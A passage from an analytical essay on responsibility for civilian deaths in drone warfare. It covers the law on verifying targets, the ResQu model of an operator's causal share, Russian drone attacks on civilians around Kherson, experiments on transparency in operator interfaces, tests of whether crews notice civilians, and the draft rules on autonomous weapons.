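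The best objection is that designers are too far from any particular strike. They don't know where a force will use their product, and users often use technology in ways its makers never imagined. Many people also contribute to each product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. If everybody from the programmer to the pilot shares the duty, each can blame somebody else.

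But designers have a duty to address foreseeable kinds of failure, even if they don't foresee particular strikes. They can measure how often a filter misses children, tell the buyer, and avoid displays that make an unsearched area look empty. A buyer who then uses the filter in terrain where it hasn't been tested takes over much of the responsibility.

The working agreements are open to Rooksby's objection. An operator cannot fairly be held responsible for the terms if she doesn't know the software's error rates or if her superiors wrote the agreement for her. If an interface supplies every relevant fact mainly to make the operator responsible, it could also overwhelm her with warnings. The maker could then say that she had been told about the child, even if nobody in her position would have noticed the warning.

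### What a reasonable commander would have concluded

The law has a similar standard for commanders. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic over the devastation of northern Norway. The judges considered the conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time". Talbert and Wolfendale report that scholars disagree about what this rule requires. Yasmin Naqvi thinks a commander's belief must be honest and reasonable, given the information available and a good-faith effort to check it. Marko Milanovic argues that under the law of armed conflict an honest belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable.

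Whether missing knowledge excuses a drone operator depends largely on what counts as "available" information. Information may be on the operator's screen, in raw video she could open, in an analyst's chat, or in a database in another country. If only what is on the screen counts, a worse interface makes mistakes easier to excuse, because even a reasonable person would have known less. A force could then protect its commanders from blame by showing them less.

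The duty to verify a target weakens the excuse of missing knowledge. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, so they cannot simply rely on the information they happen to receive. Article 50 adds that in case of doubt they must treat a person as a civilian. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, and one critic cited by Talbert and Wolfendale says the country accepts only a duty to take feasible precautions in good faith. Devitt notes that American military guidance has more recently introduced a presumption of civilian status.

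Breaking these rules is not necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers intentional attacks on civilians and attacks that the attacker knows will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The legal scholar Adil Haque objects that attackers can therefore be acquitted even when their mistake was unreasonable. On his reading, a commander who never considered whether civilians were present would lack the required knowledge. The three operators who missed the boy would not be guilty of these crimes, and nor would the people who assigned the feeds or set the threshold. Haque proposes a new crime of negligent killing for attackers who should have known that their victims had protected status.

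The Protocol does not mention interfaces, so whether the duty to verify covers choosing or configuring one is a matter of interpretation. The case for including configuration is strong when someone sets up a system for a particular operation. A commander who switches off an alert for children, or tells operators to look only at detections scoring over 0.9, is deciding how his force will verify its targets. If keeping the alert on is practical, doing so would seem to count as a feasible precaution. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, not only when planning a single attack.

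Buying the interface is harder to treat as part of planning an attack. An official who chooses software five years before a war is not planning an attack, and a commander can use only the equipment he has. Quéguiner points out that the law does not oblige attackers to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, which supports excluding the purchase. But a commander who knows that his equipment can't show who is present still has to seek information elsewhere, or hold fire if the doubt remains. The Protocol's Article 36 also requires states to review whether new weapons would be lawful to use. A state could reasonably include the interface in that review when operators can verify targets only through it.

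### A formula for the operator's contribution

These arguments leave open how much an operator actually influences the outcome when software does most of the analysis. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this. For an operator who makes the final decision after software has classified an object, the formula is:

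Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (attack or not), Y is the software's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is how uncertain the outcome is before the classification is known, and H(Z | Y) is how uncertain it remains afterwards. In the model, any remaining uncertainty comes from the human. The result is 0 if the classification always determines the outcome and 1 if it has no bearing on it.

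Suppose the software classifies half of all objects as targets and the other half as non-targets, and the operator follows it 90% of the time in either case. The operator then attacks half of all objects, so H(Z) is 1 bit. H(Z | Y) is about 0.47 bits, which gives her 47% of the responsibility. If she follows the software 99% of the time, her share falls to 8%.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a theoretical weapon that looks for targets among similar objects. The human and the software observe different evidence, and the human combines the two rationally. Sensitivity is a standard measure of how well each can tell targets from other objects. When the software was more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's share dropped below 20%. When it was more than three times as sensitive, the share was close to zero, even though the human could always overrule the software. They conclude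 that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

The operator's share also depended on her values. When the software was three times as sensitive as the operator, her share rose to 40–50% if her threshold for attacking differed from the software's by a factor of more than ten. An operator who worries much more than the designers did about killing civilians therefore keeps more influence, because she is more willing to overrule the software.

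The formula measures an average causal contribution over many decisions. It doesn't measure blame or good judgement, or identify who was responsible for a particular strike. An operator who ignores the software and tosses a coin scores 100%, while one who checks every case carefully and always finds that the software was right scores zero, even though she would have caught an error if there had been one.

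The model also assumes that the operator knows how accurate the software is, that neither the operator nor the software changes over time, and that the time available for the decision doesn't matter. Holbrook's participants, who mostly deferred to random advice, did not know how bad that advice was. If the operator's share is 8%, the formula does not divide the other 92% among the engineer, the commander and the official who bought the system.

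A low score is still a useful warning that the operator can become what Douer and Meyer describe as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails although she contributed little to the failure. But a low score can also be the operator's own fault, if she approves everything without looking.

### Operators who could see their victims

Russian drone operators around the Ukrainian city of Kherson attacked people they knew were civilians. Much of the concern about undersupply, oversupply and filtering assumes that operators would act rightly if they knew the facts, but these operators knew them and did not. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, covers attacks from July 2024 onwards in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro River. By May 2025, when it was published,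 the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds, according to official sources.

The operators watched live video from their drones. Most attacks took place in daylight with good visibility, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the times and places of the incidents it investigated. Drones followed people on foot and on bicycles before dropping explosives on them. In January 2025 a 33-year-old man hid under a tree when he saw a drone following him. The drone stopped above him and dropped an explosive, which wounded his leg in five places. In some attacks on cars, operators waited until the passengers opened the doors, which probably made the explosion deadlier. They also attacked ambulances.

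The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area and established the locations of 124 published videos. Many came from Telegram channels linked to the Russian units involved, which edited them to look like video games and added music and threats. The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes. It also concluded that they had committed the crime against humanity of murder, because the attacks were widespread, systematic and part of a coordinated policy. Russia did not answer the Commission's questions. The Commission also examined Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in the province but could not corroborate them without access or information from Russia.

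Other investigations support the main finding. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that Russian operators appeared to be attacking civilians "deliberately or recklessly", and cited their high-resolution video as evidence of intent. In October, UN News (2025) reported that the Commission had traced such attacks over more than 300 kilometres in three provinces and had also found the crime against humanity of forcible transfer. HRMMU's *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by UN human rights monitors that analyses 3,030 civilian casualties, notes that most short-range drones in use have live cameras that let operators hit moving people, so missing cameras do not generally explain civilian deaths from small drones.

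The footage shows that Russian operators repeatedly attacked people they could recognise as civilians. It can't show how often they mistook civilians for soldiers, because the units linked to the channels probably chose which videos to publish. A sharper image or fewer video feeds would not have protected the man under the tree, and might have helped the operator find him sooner.

The Telegram posts declared part of the area a "red zone" in which any transport was a legitimate target. Some operators may have believed this, but ignorance of law or morality is a much weaker excuse than ignorance of the facts. Talbert and Wolfendale argue that a prisoner can rightly blame a soldier who tortures him, even if training has convinced the soldier that torturing prisoners is permissible, because the soldier's actions still show disregard for the prisoner. The same reasoning applies to an operator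 who sees a woman on a bicycle and regards her as a target because of the road she is on.

The Kherson attacks also challenge the view that game-like interfaces excuse operators. A senior practitioner at a Kherson hospital told the Commission that the soldiers were dropping explosives as if they were playing a video game. Emotional detachment may help explain how they could do it, but they still knew from the clear video that they were attacking civilians, so ignorance does not excuse them. The recordings also became evidence against them.

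## Designing and testing an interface that keeps relevant facts in view

A better interface might have helped in Uruzgan and Minab. There, unlike at Kherson, people who meant to hit legitimate targets lacked facts that someone else on their own side had already noticed.

### Two views of the same scene

In the partnership architecture, proposed in 2015, the machine acts as a second observer instead of a filter. The human and the machine analyze the same scene at the same time and store their interpretations separately. The machine keeps updating its interpretation even when the operator is busy with something else. Comparing the two interpretations shows where they differ and what supports each. If the operator has counted six people in a courtyard and the machine has counted seven, she has a reason to look again.

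Working agreements set out in advance which tasks the crew does and which the software does. For example, an operator might let the software identify easily recognised objects, such as a radar installation, but identify ambiguous ones herself. A crew can start with little automation and delegate more once it knows how well the software performs.

Comparing the operator's classification with the machine's can expose an error only if one of them is right. Suppose each classifies the same 200 people an hour as armed or unarmed, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 36 people, and at 30 seconds each the operator will need 18 minutes of every hour to settle the disagreements. They will also both be wrong about two people, and the screen will show agreement. If the same shadows and blur mislead both, they will disagree less often but share more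 errors.

The working agreements can also undermine the comparison between the operator's assessment and the machine's, because an operator who has delegated an object stops assessing it herself. For any one object, the design can save her time or check her judgment, but not both. A sensible agreement would therefore let her delegate vehicles and equipment but always have her judge for herself who is near the target. She should also record her own count before she sees the machine's, or she may copy it.

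Working agreements do not ensure that operators receive the morally relevant facts, although the proponents conclude that they do. A crew could agree to rely on software to detect people surrendering even though the software has no category for surrender.

Their evidence comes from *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010), which describes how eight naval officers used the system in a realistic simulation of a command centre. Efficiency improved by 60% overall and by 65% in the more complicated scenarios, and the researchers found no negative side effects. The officers liked the working agreements, especially under time pressure, and were relieved to leave the easy tasks to the machine.

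None of this shows that the officers perceived more of the morally relevant facts. An officer can work faster and enjoy the system while overlooking a fishing boat next to a target. Some officers said they did not fully agree with the machine's interpretation but accepted and respected it. That could be good teamwork or automation bias, and the researchers would have to check who was right each time to tell which. Eight people is also a very small sample. A problem that affects one officer in five would affect none of the eight about 17% of the time.

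### Matching the remedy to the failure

Other designs address specific ways that facts get lost. Each takes some of the operator's time. The times below are assumptions that a military force would have to replace with its own measurements.

An interface that replaces the picture with an alert can include a button that opens the raw video, but people may not press it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) asked students to choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of a series of missions. Software that was right 80% of the time advised them, and in some missions they could choose to see how it had reached its advice. They did so only 41% of the time, although the extra information appeared without delay. In the second of two experiments, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it.

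The students asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when the screen labelled it high-risk, even though mistakes on those missions cost them more money. An operator who feels sure that a man is a fighter won't find the case difficult and may never open the video. The video should therefore open automatically whenever the software proposes a strike. If each viewing takes 20 seconds, ten proposals an hour would take just over three minutes, while all 244 alerts in the earlier example of a child detector would take 81 minutes.

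A map can also shade ground that no camera has covered in the last minute and list the categories that the software can detect. A frame at 10 centimetres per pixel covers about 0.02 square kilometres, so if the shading applied to a whole district of four square kilometres, 99.5% of the map would be shaded and operators would soon ignore it. The shading would be more useful if it were limited to the area where the weapon could hurt people. If that area is a circle with a radius of 100 metres, one frame covers at most two-thirds of it. The operator has to move the camera to check the rest, which might take 20 seconds, and she can't watch the target during that time.

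Alerts for signs of civilians would correct the emphasis on threats, but they would also produce the false alarms discussed earlier. The designer can limit these by showing the alerts only for the area around a proposed target. If one strike in five then produces a false alarm that takes 30 seconds to check, the false alarms add an average of six seconds per strike. The software could also be misused, since it would have helped the operators at Kherson find civilians.

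Showing when somebody last observed a place would help with failures like the one at Minab, where the planners' database still listed a school as a military site. The interface should show this date rather than the date of the last edit, which can make an old observation look recent. Somebody would then have to check the old entries. If 300 entries were more than a year old and each took 20 minutes to check, the work would take 100 hours. A force with less time could check only the places it is about to strike.

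At Uruzgan, the remedy would have been a direct channel for analysts to send the ground commander a short objection before a strike, such as "we see two children, the crew sees none". He would have to acknowledge it. He was already overtasked, so sending him everything the analysts typed would probably have made things worse. The exchange might take 30 seconds, which could be too long if his troops were under fire. The channel would also pass on the analysts' mistakes, such as the rifles they wrongly reported.

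The video, the camera sweep, the civilian alert and the analysts' message would together take about 76 seconds per strike. A crew that has watched one house all day has time for this, but a pilot who connects to each of five bombers for a few minutes may have to supervise fewer of them.

### Displays that show the machine's reasoning

Another remedy is to show operators why the software recommends something and how uncertain that recommendation is. Researchers call this transparency and usually distinguish three levels of it: the software's goals, its reasoning, and the predicted result of following its advice.

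Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended a best and a second-best plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent's advice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not increase.

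That was encouraging, because earlier research had found that explanations slowed people down. Later experiments have mostly produced similar results for speed and workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), by Gegoff and colleagues, found that correct decisions took 13.5 seconds with high transparency and 18.0 with medium transparency. Participants also rated their workload lower, but they trusted the system no more.

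For strikes, it matters more whether people catch the software's mistakes. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) measured this separately in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. For 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed the software's calculations, including which hazards it had taken into account. If the software had overlooked a hazard, that hazard's symbol was missing from the graph, so a careful reader could catch the error.

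| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With high transparency, students made better use of right advice but rejected wrong advice no more often. Three of every four recommendations were right, so these rates give an overall accuracy of about 83% with low transparency and 87% with high. The students had scored about 83% in practice missions without any advice. The software therefore seems to have helped them only with high transparency, and only a little, although the comparison is rough because they were still learning during practice.

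If the software is proposing strikes, the improvement reduces the less dangerous error, which is rejecting a correct proposal. That may let a fighter escape, whereas accepting a wrong proposal may kill a civilian. Tatasciore and colleagues later pooled six of their group's experiments and found the same pattern. High transparency made people faster, more accurate overall and more trusting, but also more inclined to agree with the software and no better at rejecting bad advice. Perhaps people treat a detailed explanation as a sign of competence and don't check it.

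Telling people how confident the software was didn't solve this either. Half of the 131 students saw accurate labels showing whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the researchers had taught them that these meant 90% and 60%. Students relied on the software less when it was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more of its good advice, so the labels had no net benefit. They rejected wrong advice 64% of the time when the software was highly confident and 74% when it was somewhat confident. Similarly, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that adding information about uncertainty to a display did not increase trust further. That may not be a failure, since learning that the software is unsure shouldn't always make an operator trust it more.

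The least favourable results come from trained military pilots. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do several tasks at once in a simulator, with software that could take over when their workload rose. The pilots' workload increased when displays explained what the automation was doing and why. They understood the situation better, and were better at anticipating what would happen next, when the displays explained less. The amount of explanation had no significant effect on trust.

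The difference may be due more to the task than to the participants. The students made one decision at a time and could give the explanation their full attention, whereas the aviators had to read it while doing other work. A drone operator following video, chat and radio is in a situation more like the aviators', although the aviators' simulation did not involve drones. Rajabiyazdi also found no clear average benefit of transparency for task performance in a meta-analysis of ten studies.

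Vogl and colleagues recommend displays that explain little by default and give explanations on request or at selected moments. One reason to prefer selected moments is that operators, like the students who rarely asked for explanations, might not request them. For a drone, the best moment is probably just before a strike, and the explanation should focus on what could make the proposal wrong.

The aviators also kept a much better understanding of the situation when they could choose whether to hand a task to the automation than when it took over by itself. A pilot who switches between several drones might also benefit from choosing when to switch, but that would need testing.

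### A test of what operators notice

In the experiments, students had to choose the better vehicle for a mission. An operator could choose correctly with an interface that hides everyone near the target, so a test of moral perception has to include direct questions about those people.

An established method for measuring situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, needs little change to test such an interface. The engineer Mica Endsley developed it in the 1980s, and Vogl and colleagues used it in their study. Researchers stop a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and ask factual questions about the scene. Because the simulator records the scene, they can mark the answers right or wrong and don't have to rely on people's ratings of their own awareness.

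For a drone interface, the questions would come from the checklist of relevant facts:

- How many people are within 100 metres of the target, and could any of them be children?
- Is anyone surrendering or wounded?
- What is the evidence that the target is a fighter, and how old is it?
- What would the strike achieve?
- Is there an emptier place further along the route, or another way to stop the target?
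- Who approved the strike, and on what conditions?

The test should accept "I can't tell" as an answer, and sometimes as the only correct one. If a roof blocks the view into a house and nobody has been watching the door, an operator who says the house is empty is wrong, even if it happens to be empty. If many operators say it is empty, the interface is not making clear what information is missing.

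The questions can also reveal the purpose of the test, because an operator who has been asked about children will look for them in later scenes. Researchers can reduce this by mixing in questions about irrelevant details, such as the colour of a truck, and by comparing only the answers each crew gives at its first pause. They should also make civilians and surrenders about as rare as they are on real missions, which requires running many more scenes.

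Suppose crews use two interfaces in 100 scenes each. With either one, they classify the target correctly in 90 scenes. Civilians are visible near the target in 40 of the 100 scenes.

| Result | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Target classified correctly | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Civilians noticed when visible | 32 of 40 (80%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| Civilians missed | 8 | 22 |
| Civilians reported when none were visible | 9 of 60 (15%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
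| Correct about civilians overall | 83 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Interface B leads crews to miss civilians almost three times as often, but a buyer who looked only at target accuracy would see no difference. The overall score for civilians understates the difference, because interface B's few false reports partly offset its many misses.

Interface A helps crews tell scenes with civilians from scenes without them, and does not merely make crews readier to report civilians. Psychologists measure this ability with d′ (d-prime), which converts the rates of correct and false reports into standard scores and subtracts the second from the first. A higher value means that people are better at telling the two kinds of scene apart. For interface A, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.04) = 1.88, and for interface B it is −0.13 − (−1.64) = 1.51.

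The number of scenes matters too. If the scenes are independent, the 35-point difference in civilians noticed has a 95% margin of error of about 20 points. With only eight civilian scenes per interface, the margin would be about 44 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

After the questions, the simulation should continue so that researchers can see whether the crew fires. If a crew correctly reports two children and fires anyway, the problem is not the display. Researchers should also score noticing and performance separately, because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and task performance.

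A simulation can't reproduce fear for one's own troops or the expectation of attack that misled people at Uruzgan. Briefing half the crews to expect an attack would at least show how much a false expectation changes what they report.

### What the rules require of an interface

No major rule yet requires a test like this. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, and it must give them feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. But an interface could meet these requirements by showing that the weapon is armed and working, without showing who is standing next to the target.

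The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have dealt more with testing. The December 2025 draft from CCW GGE LAWS would require states to ensure that operators and their superiors understand what a weapon can and cannot do. Its measures include realistic simulations, training, and steps to reduce bias in data. One delegation at a 2026 session asked for tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A state could still satisfy the draft by testing whether the weapon finds its targets, without checking what its operators noticed.

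The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the text for not fully reflecting the group's progress but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries proposed starting those negotiations in November. But decisions needed consensus, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, 2026).

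Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The United States argues that existing law does not require the stronger wording and that this wording could restrict legitimate military capabilities. The American wording offers weaker protection when an operator's screen is misleading, because she can judge in good faith from a map that leaves out a child.

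National and regional plans have so far produced more studies and guidance than binding requirements for what a screen must show. A human-factors annex from the European Defence Agency lists civilians around the target area among the people affected by military AI, which prompts designers to consider them. Fraunhofer FKIE's *NIMBUS*, a study for the German armed forces, links interface design for unmanned vehicles to people's roles and to legal and safety requirements. Its scenario is the protection of underwater infrastructure in the Baltic Sea, which has little in common with a strike in a village. Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting is stricter and leaves the decision to a person, but it doesn't specify what that person must be able to see.

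A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover the screen on which a person approves targets that software proposes, but the general duties to verify targets and review new weapons would still apply.

### What meaningful human control adds

A person can satisfy a rule that requires human approval just by pressing a button. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to demand more than that, though Puscas notes that the phrase's legal and practical implications remain unclear.

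Van den Hoven, who developed the argument about epistemic niches, proposed two conditions with the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio in 2018. The "tracking" condition requires the system's behavior to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation. The "tracing" condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own moral responsibility for it. An operator with ten seconds to approve the label "possible fighter" satisfies a rule requiring approval, but she probably fails the tracking condition, because she would approve the label whether or not a child was standing next to the man.

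Researchers could show crews the same 100 scenes with and without two visible children near the target. If crews approve 88 strikes without the children and 84 with them, the children have hardly affected the decisions, even though a human approved every strike. If approvals fall from 88 to 10, human control is preventing some strikes when children are nearby. Pausing the scenes to ask crews factual questions about them would show whether crews approved the remaining strikes because they didn't see the children or because they disregarded them.

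Meaningful control also includes decisions made before the operator sees a target. Puscas describes practical limits on the weapon itself, such as the types of target it may attack; on where and for how long it may operate; and on how people supervise it during use. The first two matter most when jamming cuts the link, because a commander can still confine the drone to a stretch of road where civilians are unlikely to be.

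*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, 2023) proposes methods for analysing, designing and evaluating meaningful human control. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) bases oversight of military surveillance drones on what people can observe before and after a flight, so it does not depend on assumptions about the drone's inner workings or on the operator's technical skill. Before an armed drone is deployed, testers could measure how often crews using its interface notice civilians. After a flight, reviewers could compare the recorded video with what the operator's screen showed at the time, including on missions that ended without a strike.

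Operators with full control can still misuse it, as the attacks around Kherson showed, so a rule about control would have to work alongside the existing ban on attacking civilians.
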